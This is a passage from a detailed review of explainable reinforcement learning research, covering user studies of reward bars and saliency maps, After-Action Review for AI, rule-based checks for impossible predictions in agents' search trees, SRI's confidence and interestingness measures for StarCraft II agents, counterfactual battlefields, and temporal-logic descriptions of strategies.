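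Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared people who received explanations with people who received none. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. The researchers built their own game because StarCraft II offers so many possible actions that different participants would have noticed different decisions. At each turn the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants, much as in the tactical mini-game from Pocius and colleagues. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its friends are damaged.

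Like the agent in that mini-game, this one learned a Q-value for each kind of reward (six here, such as damaging an enemy fort) and added them up to choose its target. Anderson and colleagues showed these Q-values as reward bars. The bars are a simple case of embedded self-prediction, in which the agent forecasts rewards and the combining function just adds them. The researchers also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that matter most to an output. They made the maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each Q-value changed.

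Participants saw the reward bars, the saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic concepts and some finer points.

People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group, who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When the groups were pooled, people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The study is good evidence that the combination beats no explanation, but much weaker evidence that people need the maps as well as the bars, since Anderson and colleagues don't report a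 direct test of both against bars alone.

Eight participants noticed that the agent's forecasts for damage to friends were strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy. Nobody could have seen this in a replay. The forecasts were far too negative, since after training the agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other choice. The cause was the training algorithm, SARSA, which learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore, some of which had hit friends.

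All eight had seen the reward bars. Eight is a small number, and this was one of four concepts that the researchers picked from 18 because the groups differed on them. Still, this is a rare case in which people learned something from an explanation about the agent's own values that was in neither the rules nor the replay. Embedded self-prediction should avoid this fault, because its forecasts assume that the agent will take its best action from then on.

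The prediction results were more mixed. Accuracy depended heavily on the decision, and no group improved over time. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of people without any explanation were right, so explanations had little room to help. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. On three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best.

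The group with both explanations could best describe the agent but was not reliably better at predicting it, and too much information seems to be part of the reason. On one of those three decisions, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while another who had both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

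### After-Action Review for AI

If people struggle with a lot of information, it may help to guide them through it. The US Army has used after-action reviews since the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises by asking what should have happened, what did happen and why. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted this into a procedure for one person assessing an AI agent, which they call After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. After an introduction to the game and the agent's goal, the person repeats four steps:

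1. Say what should happen in the next few rounds.
2. Watch the rounds and describe what happened.
3. Say why it happened, then look at the agent's explanation and answer again.
4. Say what they would change about the agent's decisions, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.

The session ends with a questionnaire. The order of the steps seems sensible, because people have to say what they expect before they know the result.

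For this study the Oregon State group used a different Tug of War agent, which decides by searching through possible futures. One network picks out promising purchases for both players, a second predicts the state of the game after the next wave, and a third estimates the chance of winning from a predicted state. The agent looks two waves ahead and chooses the purchase that leads to the best result if the opponent makes its best reply. The possibilities it considers form a search tree, which also serves as an explanation. Like the forecasts in embedded self-prediction, the tree is part of the computation that produced the decision.

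Mai and colleagues tested the procedure on 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no AI classes. In two-hour sessions, each student reviewed every third decision of a 22-decision game, plus the last one. The diagram showed only the four best purchases for each side, according to the agent's estimates.

Many of the students said that the procedure kept their thinking organised, and only one said it didn't help. The researchers also graded the students' remarks on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that teachers use to classify kinds of learning. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluating, at least once, and all but one reached the sixth, creating. The levels describe the kind of reasoning, so a justified judgement can reach the fifth level even if it is wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this was due to AAR/AI.

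Several students read too much into the diagrams, even though the diagrams explained the agent faithfully. One thought the agent had followed "a whole game plan from the beginning", and another was certain that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent looks only two waves ahead, so its search contains no such plan. Its estimate of the chance of winning does reflect the rest of the game, but only as a number.

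Another difficulty is that the diagram shows four purchases, and one experienced player complained that the best options weren't among them. If the first network discards a good purchase before the search begins, the tree doesn't compare it with the others. The correct answer to a player who asks why the agent didn't choose it would be that the agent never examined it, and the diagram doesn't show why.

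Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, extended this work with a second qualitative study, which compared search trees with the simpler explanations available for an agent that only assigns a value to each action. To keep the play identical, they used the same searching agent for both and made the simpler explanations by cutting its tree down to what the simpler agent would have. The procedure again helped people organise their thoughts and consider the agent from many angles. With the full trees, people could also show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

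This advantage makes sense because a tree predicts a specific next state, such as the number of Marines in the top lane, and the game shows 30 seconds later whether the prediction was right. A bare estimate of an 80% chance of winning is much harder to refute, since it implies losing one game in five on average.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues moved from general assessment to locating an agent's bugs, so that users can judge when to rely on it. Oregon State University reports that people who used an after-action review designed for AI found far more bugs, and found them more consistently, though this is the university's account of its own project and should be read with some caution. If the benefit is real, it concerns the review procedure as much as the explanation, and a study that changes both at once can't show which one helped.

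### Finding impossible predictions in search trees

Experts can use the trees to check the agent's individual predictions. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case study in which five people who had built the agent or its software worked together for about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost.

The trees are large. In the first wave the agent considers up to 20 purchases of its own and 10 replies, and in the second up to five and three, which gives as many as 3,000 possible outcomes per decision. The team soon gave up on the early decisions, where most purchases had similar estimated chances of winning. They concentrated on moments just before the estimate dropped sharply and on decisions where it varied a lot between purchases. They found several kinds of error:

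- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow.
- It predicted enemy Immortals although the enemy had no building to produce them.
- It predicted different numbers of Marines in the bottom lane depending on purchases in the top lane, although the lanes don't affect each other.
- It predicted that its base would be destroyed, then continued the search past the end of the game and estimated some chance of winning.
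- For two nearly identical futures, it expected to win in the bottom lane in one and in the top lane in the other.

In the last case, common sense suggests that something is wrong. In the others, the rules of the game settle whether something is wrong, so they are an independent check on the predictions of the agent's networks.

Errors of this kind are easy to describe in general terms, so a program can look for more of them. The team wrote a script to find bases that regain health and ran it on six lost games. In four of those games, the agent made this mistake shortly before losing, and some of the predicted health gains were over 10%.

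In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned the script into a general tool. A user writes a rule that the agent's predictions should never break, and the tool searches every tree in a game for violations. A rule can concern a single state, a change from one state to the next, or a symmetry, such as that swapping the two lanes should also swap the predictions. The agent in this study won 80 to 90% of its games against various opponents. The developers examined a game it lost, in which its trees contained 103,520 predicted changes of state.

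| Impossible prediction | Violations |
|---|---|
| Enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 |
| Enemy base loses health although the agent has no buildings to produce attackers | 6,311 |
| Agent's own top base regains health | 2,403 |
| Immortals on the field without a building to produce them | 663 |

About a quarter of the predictions were therefore impossible in at least one respect, yet this agent usually wins. Many of the errors may be harmless. In an example from the tool's interface, a base's health rises from 1,991 to 1,994 points out of 2,000, which would hardly change a purchase. The counts measure only how common the errors are. To find out how much they matter, a researcher could correct the impossible values in a tree, redo the search and check whether the agent still prefers the same purchase.

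Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning also tried the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that should usually hold, and 16 rested on a misunderstanding and would have flagged mistakes the agent hadn't made. About two thirds of the valid rules were not adapted from the examples the students had received, so people new to the agent can evidently write useful tests of their own.

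In *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* (2021), Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues built a related visual tool that takes domain experts through AAR/AI on a larger scale. Members of the group have since looked for faults in other kinds of AI. In a 2026 field study of three product teams, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues looked for features of AI products that exclude some users.

Checking predictions in this way requires a tree that people can read. The Tug of War agent searches over states described by building counts, base health and the number of troops in each part of a lane. Some stronger systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, search over learned internal codes with no agreed meaning. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues know of no reliable way to translate such codes into terms like "health" or "Marines". Without a translation, nobody can write the rule that a base's health must never rise.

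## Measuring where an agent is confident or out of its depth

A policy's action probabilities and a value function's estimates mean the same thing in any task, whether the agent plays StarCraft II or balances a pole. SRI International's "interestingness" analysis uses these outputs and the rewards to compute a few numbers for every timestep, so people can look for moments when an agent is decisive, hesitant or surprised.

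Sequeira and colleagues applied the analysis to the competence version of SRI's Command Center task, in which the agent gives one order to each type of unit. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. According to *CAML*, DARPA's summary of its programme on "competency-aware" machine learning, a current system can perform well in conditions similar to its training but cannot show users how likely it is to succeed in particular conditions.

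A separate program computes the numbers from the outputs of the agent's networks, and the agent doesn't use them. The SRI papers nonetheless describe the analysis as introspection by the agent.

### The five measures

V-trace, the algorithm that trained the agent, produces two networks. The policy network outputs a probability for each order, and the value network estimates the future reward V(s). The program converts their outputs into five measures, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

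Value is the value network's estimate on a new scale:

Value(t) = 2 V₀₁(sₜ) − 1

V₀₁ is the estimate rescaled so that the lowest in all the recorded battles becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A Value of 1 therefore marks the most promising moment in the recordings, which need not be a certain win. Sequeira and colleagues want the measures to work during a battle, using only data up to the current step, so the scale for Value has to come from earlier battles.

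Goal Conduciveness is the speed at which that estimate rises or falls:

Goal Conduciveness(t) = sin(arctan(100 × slope of V₀₁))

The program calculates the slope from the last three estimates. The sine and arctangent keep the result between −1 and 1. Goal Conduciveness is 0.10 if V₀₁ rises by 0.001 per step and 0.71 if V₀₁ rises by 0.01 per step. A sudden fall may point to an event that a human operator should look into.

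Incongruity compares what the agent expected with what it got:

Incongruity(t) = [rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)] ÷ range of rewards

Suppose the value network estimated a future reward of 10 at the previous step. The agent then receives a reward of 1, and the new estimate is 12. With no discounting, the difference is 1 + 12 − 10 = 3, so things are going better than expected.

Confidence depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the n possible orders:

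Confidence(t) = 1 − 2J, where J = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) ÷ ln n

J is 0 if one order has all the probability and 1 if all orders are equally likely, so Confidence runs from 1 down to −1.

For this agent, Riskiness uses only the two highest probabilities:

Riskiness(t) = 2(highest − second highest) − 1

Suppose an agent chooses among four possible orders with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum in J is about 0.94 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so J is 0.68 and Confidence is −0.36. Confidence is therefore negative even though the agent would give the same order seven times out of ten. Riskiness is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2.

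The score also depends on the number of orders. With 20 orders, if one has a probability of 0.7 and the rest share the remaining 0.3 equally, Confidence is about 0.00. Comparing Confidence is therefore reasonable between unit types with the same list of orders, but not between games with different numbers of actions.

Riskiness is supposed to measure how much damage a wrong action could do. For an agent with Q-values, the program could measure this by subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's. The StarCraft II agent has no Q-values, and its probabilities are a poor substitute because an agent can strongly prefer an order that makes little difference to the result. Sequeira and colleagues also suggest that Riskiness could reveal a single very undesirable action, but the printed formula can't do this. It gives a Riskiness of −1 both for probabilities of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and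 0.01 and for four equal probabilities.

In practice, Riskiness is a second measure of decisiveness for this agent. Sequeira and colleagues expect it to be similar to Confidence, and the two differ by at most 0.13 in the averages they report for groups of battles.

The program computes Confidence and Riskiness separately for Marines, Marauders, siege tanks and Banshees, and also averages each over the four types. With the other three measures, this makes 13 numbers per timestep.

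Confidence and Riskiness summarize the probabilities that determine the agent's orders, so they describe its decision process. Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity come from the value network, which helps train the policy but has no effect on orders after training. If Value falls just before a retreat, the policy and value networks may have responded to the same danger, but the lower estimate did not cause the retreat.

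### Confidence and skill can come apart

A policy can put nearly all its probability on a bad order, and a skilled policy can spread its probability widely. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, turned the method into a software toolkit and tested it on two more agents, one playing the Atari game Breakout and one controlling a simulated one-legged robot. The robot agent performed very well, but its average Confidence was only −0.8. (Its actions are continuous, so the toolkit uses a different formula for the spread.)

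The agent's Confidence in moving the robot's foot joint rose as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where Sequeira and Gervasio point out that moving the foot has little effect. So low Confidence may mean that the available actions are about equally good, rather than that the agent hasn't learned what to do.

The toolkit adds two measures for agents whose training algorithms support them. Stochasticity estimates how much the result of the same action varies. Familiarity uses several networks that each learned to predict the next state:

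Familiarity(t) = 1 − (2/K²) × (sum of the distances between all pairs of predictions)

K is the number of networks. If they disagree, the agent probably has little experience of the situation.

Familiarity comes closest to measuring whether an agent is out of its depth, but it requires learned predictive networks, which the StarCraft II agent does not have. None of that agent's 13 numbers directly measures how unusual a situation is. Its Confidence would be high even in a kind of battle it had never trained on, if it put 99% of its probability on one order.

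### What 1,000 battles showed

Sequeira and colleagues ran the trained agent in 1,000 randomly generated battles, averaging 160 timesteps each. The agent destroyed the Command Center in 36% of them and lost all its units in 25%. The remaining 39% ran out of time. Sequeira and Gervasio, who use the same results, say they set up the training so that their agents would not play optimally, which is sensible for a method meant to find weaknesses.

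On average, the agent was highly confident when commanding Banshees but not when commanding siege tanks. Its Confidence also fell as battles went on. Part of this fall may be a selection effect, because battles end when the agent wins, so later timesteps come increasingly from battles it has failed to win quickly.

Average Incongruity stayed near zero throughout, and Sequeira and colleagues conclude that most situations were highly predictable. This is weak evidence, because good and bad surprises cancel out in an average and training pushes the average error towards zero. The average size of the surprises, ignoring their sign, would be more informative. Individual moments of high Incongruity did make sense. Sequeira and Gervasio found them when the agent received Banshees or the enemy received reinforcements, and both events depend partly on chance.

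### Grouping battles by the agent's outputs

Next, Sequeira and colleagues grouped the 1,000 traces using only the interestingness numbers. They compared traces with dynamic time warping, which can match one timestep in a trace to several in another, because two battles may follow the same course at different speeds.

Suppose Confidence over three steps is 0.6, 0.6, −0.3 in one battle and 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 in another. Compared step by step, the two battles differ by 0.9 at the second step. Dynamic time warping instead matches both 0.6s in the first battle to the single 0.6 in the second, and the first battle's −0.3 to both −0.3s in the second. The distance is then zero, because Confidence fell from 0.6 to −0.3 in both battles and only the timing differed.

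The clustering algorithm starts with each battle in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two most dissimilar battles, one from each group. Dividing the battles into eight groups scored best on a standard measure of separation, but one group contained a single battle, so Sequeira and colleagues analysed the second-best division, which had seven.

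| What happened in the group | Mean Value | Mean Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the Command Center or a guarded building, but fail or die | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders win siege tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack an open, unprotected Command Center, or die attacking a guarded building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines win siege tanks, then die attacking the other building while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 |
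| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the Command Center | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three battles) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines destroy both guarded buildings and win siege tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The finding about aircraft is the most convincing. Mean Value is about zero in the two groups with Banshees and at most −0.39 in the others, so the value network evidently distinguishes these battles. This fits the rules of the task, since the enemy cannot shoot at aircraft. Confidence separates the groups less well, since it is almost as high in the group that mixes direct attacks on the Command Center with Marines dying at a guarded building (0.31) as in the main Banshee group (0.36).

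In all three groups with siege tanks, Value and Confidence are low, and the tanks or the whole force end up wandering. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't learned well what to do with the tanks. That is plausible, but obstacles block some lanes, and tanks can't fly over them. If the tanks had no route to the Command Center, every order would be about equally useless, and low Confidence would be appropriate, as it is for the robot in mid-air. Comparing tank battles with and without an open lane would help show whether the agent lacked skill or had no useful options.

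The largest division was between battles that started with Marines and battles that started with Marauders. Sequeira and colleagues take this as evidence that the starting unit leads to different behaviour. The clustering used no direct information about units, but eight of the 13 numbers each refer to a single unit type. The policy outputs probabilities for Marauders even when the agent has none, and the game ignores the resulting order. Training probably does little to make these probabilities meaningful, and Sequeira and colleagues don't mention leaving them out. These probabilities alone might have separated the battles, even if the agent used Marines and Marauders in the same way. Repeating the clustering without the numbers for absent units would show whether this happened.

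None of the seven groups consists of battles in which the agent starts with Marauders and gains Banshees by capturing a Starport. The algorithm may have put such battles in another group, or the agent may rarely capture a Starport when it starts with Marauders. The second would be a serious weakness, and a table of battles by starting unit and captured building would reveal it without any clustering.

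The groups come from the agent's outputs, but people wrote the descriptions after examining events and behaviour in each group, so "wander" is an observer's interpretation. Low Confidence means that the agent did not clearly favour any one order, which is consistent with aimlessness but does not prove it.

Sequeira and Gervasio later used clustering on Breakout and averaged each measure over the whole trace because trace lengths varied so much. They note that dynamic time warping is an option for traces of similar length. The StarCraft II traces also varied considerably in length, with a mean of 160 timesteps and a standard deviation of 81, so the seven groups may partly reflect how long the battles lasted.

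The separation score for Breakout favoured 14 groups, but the researchers used five to illustrate the results. In two of the five, containing 133 of the 1,000 traces, every trace had the same score and length. The agent had evidently repeated itself exactly, which makes those groups easy to find, so finding them doesn't show that the method can separate behaviour that differs in subtler ways.

### Which features go with high or low confidence

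The groups show which battles the agent hesitated in, but not which parts of the situation were associated with its hesitation. To study this, Sequeira and colleagues described every timestep with 529 features, such as the health of each force and its distance from the enemy. They extracted these features with a program that translates the game's grids into readable terms.

For each of the 13 measures, Sequeira and colleagues then trained a regressor, a model that predicts a number, to estimate the measure from the 529 features. They used gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each reducing the error left by the earlier ones. They left out Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity because the regressors for them were not accurate enough, probably since both measures depend on several timesteps and the regressors were given only one.

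SHAP values divide each prediction among the features:

predicted Confidence = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₅₂₉

Here φ₁ is the SHAP value of the first feature, the amount by which it moves this prediction above or below the average.

Across all the test data, the features with the largest effect on predicted Value were the distance to the Command Center and to the enemy in general, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the Command Center. Predicted Value was higher when the agent was healthy, the enemy was weak and the attacking units were close. Any player would expect these results, but they are a useful check that the value network has learned something reasonable.

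Sequeira and colleagues also searched the recordings for individual moments with unusually high or low values. In one battle, Confidence in the Banshees suddenly dropped at about timestep 85. The replay shows the Banshees turning from the Command Center towards the Factory, while the agent's units began to target enemy Marauders. The SHAP values reflected these changes. Sequeira and colleagues explain that the Banshees, which can normally attack the Command Center alone, were "forced" to help the ground units.

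They suggest changing the reward and retraining the agent so that its ground units avoid combat once it has Banshees. That would take a lot of work, and the explanation behind it may have cause and effect reversed. The features include the agent's orders, which come from the same probabilities that define Confidence. When the probabilities are spread out, the agent is more likely to give the Banshees an unusual order. A regressor can then learn that unusual orders predict low Confidence, even though the spread-out probabilities led to those orders. Researchers could avoid this by leaving out all features that describe the agent's current orders.

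They could also test the explanation on the agent itself. If the Banshees turned back to help the ground units, removing the enemy Marauders from the observation at timestep 85 should restore the policy's preference for attacking the Command Center. If the probabilities hardly change, something else caused the drop. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### What the SHAP values explain

SHAP explains the regressor, which approximates a summary of the policy. The policy network turns a grid of the battlefield into probabilities, the Confidence formula reduces these to one number, and the regressor predicts that number from features the network never received. Even a perfect prediction would not show which order the agent preferred. If the agent switched from a 95% probability of attacking to a 95% probability of retreating, with the other probabilities spread in the same way, its Confidence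 would not change.

Many of the 529 features also overlap. Units attacking the Command Center are usually close to it, so a regressor could predict equally well from either fact. The SHAP values would reflect whichever feature the regressor used, but the network might respond to the other one, or to both.

The test of the regressors' accuracy is also too easy. Sequeira and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the timesteps to training and the rest to testing. Neighbouring timesteps in a battle are almost identical, so most test timesteps had near-copies in the training data. A regressor could do well by memorising particular battles. Testing it on whole battles left out of training would show whether it can predict Confidence in new ones.

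The stated amount of data is also inconsistent. A thousand battles averaging 160 timesteps give 160,000 timesteps, which an 80/20 split divides into 128,000 training examples and 32,000 test examples. The paper reports about 1.3 million and 300,000, both roughly ten times too many. Sequeira and Gervasio repeat these totals in 2023, writing the larger one as 13 × 10⁵ instead of 1.3 × 10⁶. The most likely explanation is an error in the exponent that they carried over. The mistake doesn't change the SHAP results, but it makes the evidence look larger than it is. Because timesteps within a battle are so similar, the 1,000 battles are a better guide to the amount of independent data than either total.

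### An earlier test with people

Neither SRI paper tested whether these measures, groups or SHAP values help people understand the StarCraft II agent. Both describe their experiments as a necessary first step before such a study. An earlier user study, reported in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020), used simpler agents and showed people short video highlights from Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river.

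The researchers trained three agents. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another saw cars from too far away, became overcautious and reached level 2.0. The third received a very large penalty for dying in the river, so it never tried to cross and stayed on level 1. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who believed they were watching human players. Each person saw highlights chosen in six of 11 possible ways, such as situations the agent met often or situations where it was uncertain what to do.

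The table shows how far viewers' relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual performance. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Highlights shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Agent certain what to do | 0.09 | 0.02 |
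| Agent uncertain what to do | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| One highlight of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Highlights of frequent situations led to a perfect match on one question and a poor match on the other, and highlights of infrequent situations did the reverse. Mixing the two worked well for both questions. But mixing all six types of highlight worked badly and left viewers least confident in their answers. Highlights of the agent being certain did well in this table, but they misled people about where the overcautious agent spent its time. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single kind of highlight gives a correct picture of every agent.

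The exact scores depend on how the researchers converted ratings and performance to a common scale. They also asked viewers where each agent needed practice, and took the number of deaths in each region as the correct answer. That standard seems wrong, because the agent that avoided water never entered the river and so never died there. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice in the river would have been marked wrong.

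For the StarCraft II work, the study supports showing people both typical and unusual moments. It provides no evidence about the 13 numbers, because it measured certainty by counting how often the agent had chosen each action during training and testing, and it didn't show viewers clusters or SHAP values.

### Generating a battlefield that would change the measures

In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) generate altered states that can show, for example, what would have to be different for an agent with low Confidence to be more confident. They tested the method on pole balancing, on a grid game called Canniballs and on SC2 Assault, a StarCraft II scenario with the same main features as SRI's Command Center task. For SC2 Assault, they recorded 1,000 episodes of a trained agent, totaling 213,407 frames.

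The method uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a state into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and its decoder reconstructs the state from that vector. Yeh and colleagues trained the autoencoder to also predict Value, Confidence and Riskiness from the same vector. This joint training should organise the vectors so that a small movement in the right direction changes both the battlefield and the predicted measure.

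They compared three ways of finding a counterfactual:

- **Nearest recorded example:** search the recordings for the most similar state in which the measure is sufficiently different.
- **Interpolation:** move in a straight line from the original state's latent vector towards that example's vector, and stop as soon as the predicted measure has changed enough.
- **Gradient:** repeatedly move the latent vector in the direction that changes the predicted measure fastest, without aiming at any recorded example.

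"Enough" was two standard deviations for Value and 0.5 for Confidence and Riskiness. In the gradient method, each step has the form

z ← z ± λ₁ × (gradient of the predicted measure)

where z is the latent vector, λ₁ sets the size of the step, and the sign depends on whether the measure should rise or fall. A second adjustment then makes the state more plausible. Autoencoders tend to smooth away unusual details, so the method decodes z, passes the result through the autoencoder again and moves z to reduce the difference between the two versions. Interpolation uses the same adjustment once, at the end.

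For each method and environment, Yeh and colleagues ran 600 queries, 100 for raising and 100 for lowering each measure. These are the results for SC2 Assault:

| Method | Difference from the original state | Anomaly score | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded example | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
| Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
| Gradient | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

The difference is the sum of the changes across all the features of the observation. The gradient method changed about a twentieth as much as the nearest recorded example did. This is a large advantage, because a counterfactual in which half the battlefield has changed doesn't show what mattered. But the generated states are less realistic. Of the gradient method's states, 46 were anomalous by a threshold the researchers had set using scenes they labelled by hand. Typical faults in the labelled scenes were half-drawn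 units and duplicates of buildings that should be unique. The plausibility adjustment hardly helped the gradient method, which had 48 anomalies without it, but it reduced interpolation's anomalies from 20 to 4.

Joint training made a clearer difference. When Yeh and colleagues first trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct states and added the predictions afterwards, the gradient method produced 107 anomalous states instead of 46, and its share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 81%. For interpolation, the valid share fell from 67% to 44%, although its states were closer to the originals.

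An altered state counts as "valid" if the autoencoder's own predictor gives a sufficiently different result for it. The gradient method searches for states that change this predictor's output, so it could find some that do so only because of the predictor's errors and would leave the agent's Confidence as it was. Yeh and colleagues designed the method for cases in which only recordings are available, and there such a check may be the best possible. Because they had trained the StarCraft II agent themselves, they could also have run its networks on each generated battlefield and counted how often the real Value, Confidence or Riskiness changed as predicted, but they don't report doing so.

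They also leave open whether the counterfactuals are useful to people. *ACTER* (2024), which generates counterfactual sequences of actions, describes a user study in which such explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct an agent's failures. Participants may have struggled because they had to follow a long chain of events and connect several states and actions with the outcome. The counterfactuals from Yeh and colleagues should be easier to follow because each is a single altered battlefield, but a viewer still has to find the differences between two crowded maps and work out which ones matter.

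## Strategies written as temporal logic formulas

SRI's interestingness measures show when an agent hesitates but don't describe its plan. For the strategy version of the Command Center task, Sequeira and colleagues tried to recover descriptions such as "capture the Starport, then destroy the Command Center with Banshees". Their method uses only recorded battles, so it works for any agent, with or without a neural network, and they could test it on their hand-written expert, whose rules they knew.

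### Turning unit data into statements

At each timestep, a program called a feature extractor converts the game's data on units into 51 readable features, of which 25 describe conditions and 26 describe what the agent's units are doing. These are some of the definitions:

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Melee | The nearest pair of units, one from each side, is at most 5% of the board's longest distance apart |
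| Close | The nearest pair is more than 5% and at most 10% apart |
| Far | The nearest pair is more than 10% apart |
| Disadvantage | The agent's units cost less than 0.9 times as much as the enemy's |
| Under attack | The group's total health has fallen since the previous step |
| Advancing | The group is moving within 1.15 radians (about 66 degrees) of the direction of the other group |
| Between | A barrier crosses at least a quarter of the lines that connect the agent's units to the enemy's |

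The paper gives the same threshold, below 0.9, for both "advantage" and "disadvantage". This must be a misprint, and the intended threshold for an advantage is probably somewhat above 1.

Sequeira and colleagues chose the thresholds by checking whether the resulting statements described the game accurately. Even so, the terms in these statements don't always match their ordinary meanings. One Marine near the Command Center makes the whole force "close" to it. If reinforcements arrive while a group is losing health, its total health may rise, so the group doesn't count as "under attack". "Advantage" is based on what the two forces cost, although a cheap unit can beat an expensive one that it is well suited to fight.

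The statements about orders seem to include orders to units that don't exist. The random agent used for comparison starts with only one unit type, but it gave each of the four kinds of order in 67 to 69% of timesteps. That is the rate expected if all four unit types received a random order at every step, since the chance that at least one of them gets a particular kind is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

### Grouping similar battles

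An agent may use several strategies, so the method first sorts its battles into groups. Sequeira and colleagues ran the expert, a trained agent and the random agent for 1,000 battles each, and analyzed 90% of the recordings. Battles differ in length, so they converted each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, in two parts.

Conditions were measured by adding up the timesteps at which a statement was true, with later steps given less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a statement that is true for the first three steps counts as 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, while one that is true for three steps starting at step 100 counts as 1.09.

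For actions, order matters. Attacking and then retreating is a different tactic from retreating and then attacking, although the totals are the same. The method therefore takes every ordered pair of action statements, finds all the times when the first came before the second, and averages a weight that shrinks as the gap between them grows:

weight = e^(−gap in timesteps)

The weight is 0.37 for a gap of one step and 0.007 for a gap of five. Sequeira and colleagues say they chose this setting to capture long-term dependencies, but with these weights the numbers mostly reflect what happens within a few steps.

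Each of the expert's battles was represented by 4,179 numbers, all but 60 of which described pairs of actions. The same kind of clustering used in the group's work on interestingness then divided the expert's battles into four groups and the trained agent's battles into four as well.

### Eventually, always and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its formulas combine simple statements with operators that refer to time:

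| Operator | Example from a battle |
|---|---|
| Next, X | At the next step, the Banshees attack |
| Eventually, F | At some point, the Command Center is gone |
| Always, G | At every step, the infantry targets the Command Center |
| Until, U | The infantry targets the Command Center at every step until it is gone |

A trained agent rarely does anything without exception. If its infantry targets the Command Center in 95% of steps, the "always" formula is false. Sequeira and colleagues therefore use soft metric temporal logic. "Metric" means that a formula can refer to a limited period, such as the next 50 steps, and "soft" means that a statement only has to be true for a chosen share of that period. For example, "for at least 90% of the next 20 steps, the infantry targets the Command Center" is true even if the infantry does something else in one or two of those steps.

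Searching for whole strategies was infeasible because there were too many combinations, so the method instead fills in two templates, each describing one tactic.

**Condition-action:** F( C AND X( G[0, d; r](A) ) )

A strategy can take this form: at some point condition C is true, and from the next step the agent does A for at least a fraction r of a period of length d. For example, "at some point the agent has Banshees, and then they target the Command Center for 60 steps".

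**Action-goal:** F( U[1, 1000; r]( A AND NOT goal, goal ) )

At some point a period begins that ends when the goal becomes true. In at least a share r of the steps in this period, the agent does A and the goal is not yet true. An example is "the infantry targets the Command Center until it is gone".

The program tries every allowed combination of statements, with 15 values of d from 0 to 200 and four values of r from 0.7 to 1. It then joins tactics that share a statement. If having Banshees is the goal of one tactic and the condition of another, together they describe a two-stage strategy.

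Both templates are weaker than they sound in English. A condition-action formula is true if the agent responds to C with A once, even if it usually responds differently. An action-goal formula can be true because of a single step, since the period may begin just before the agent reaches the goal. A rule such as "whenever the agent has Banshees, it attacks with them" would require a different template.

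### Scoring a formula against random play

Many formulas are true of almost any battle. Sequeira and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be separating what an agent does on purpose from what merely happens in its battles. For each formula, they compare the share of the agent's battles in which it is true, p, with the share of the random agent's battles, q. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

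D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))
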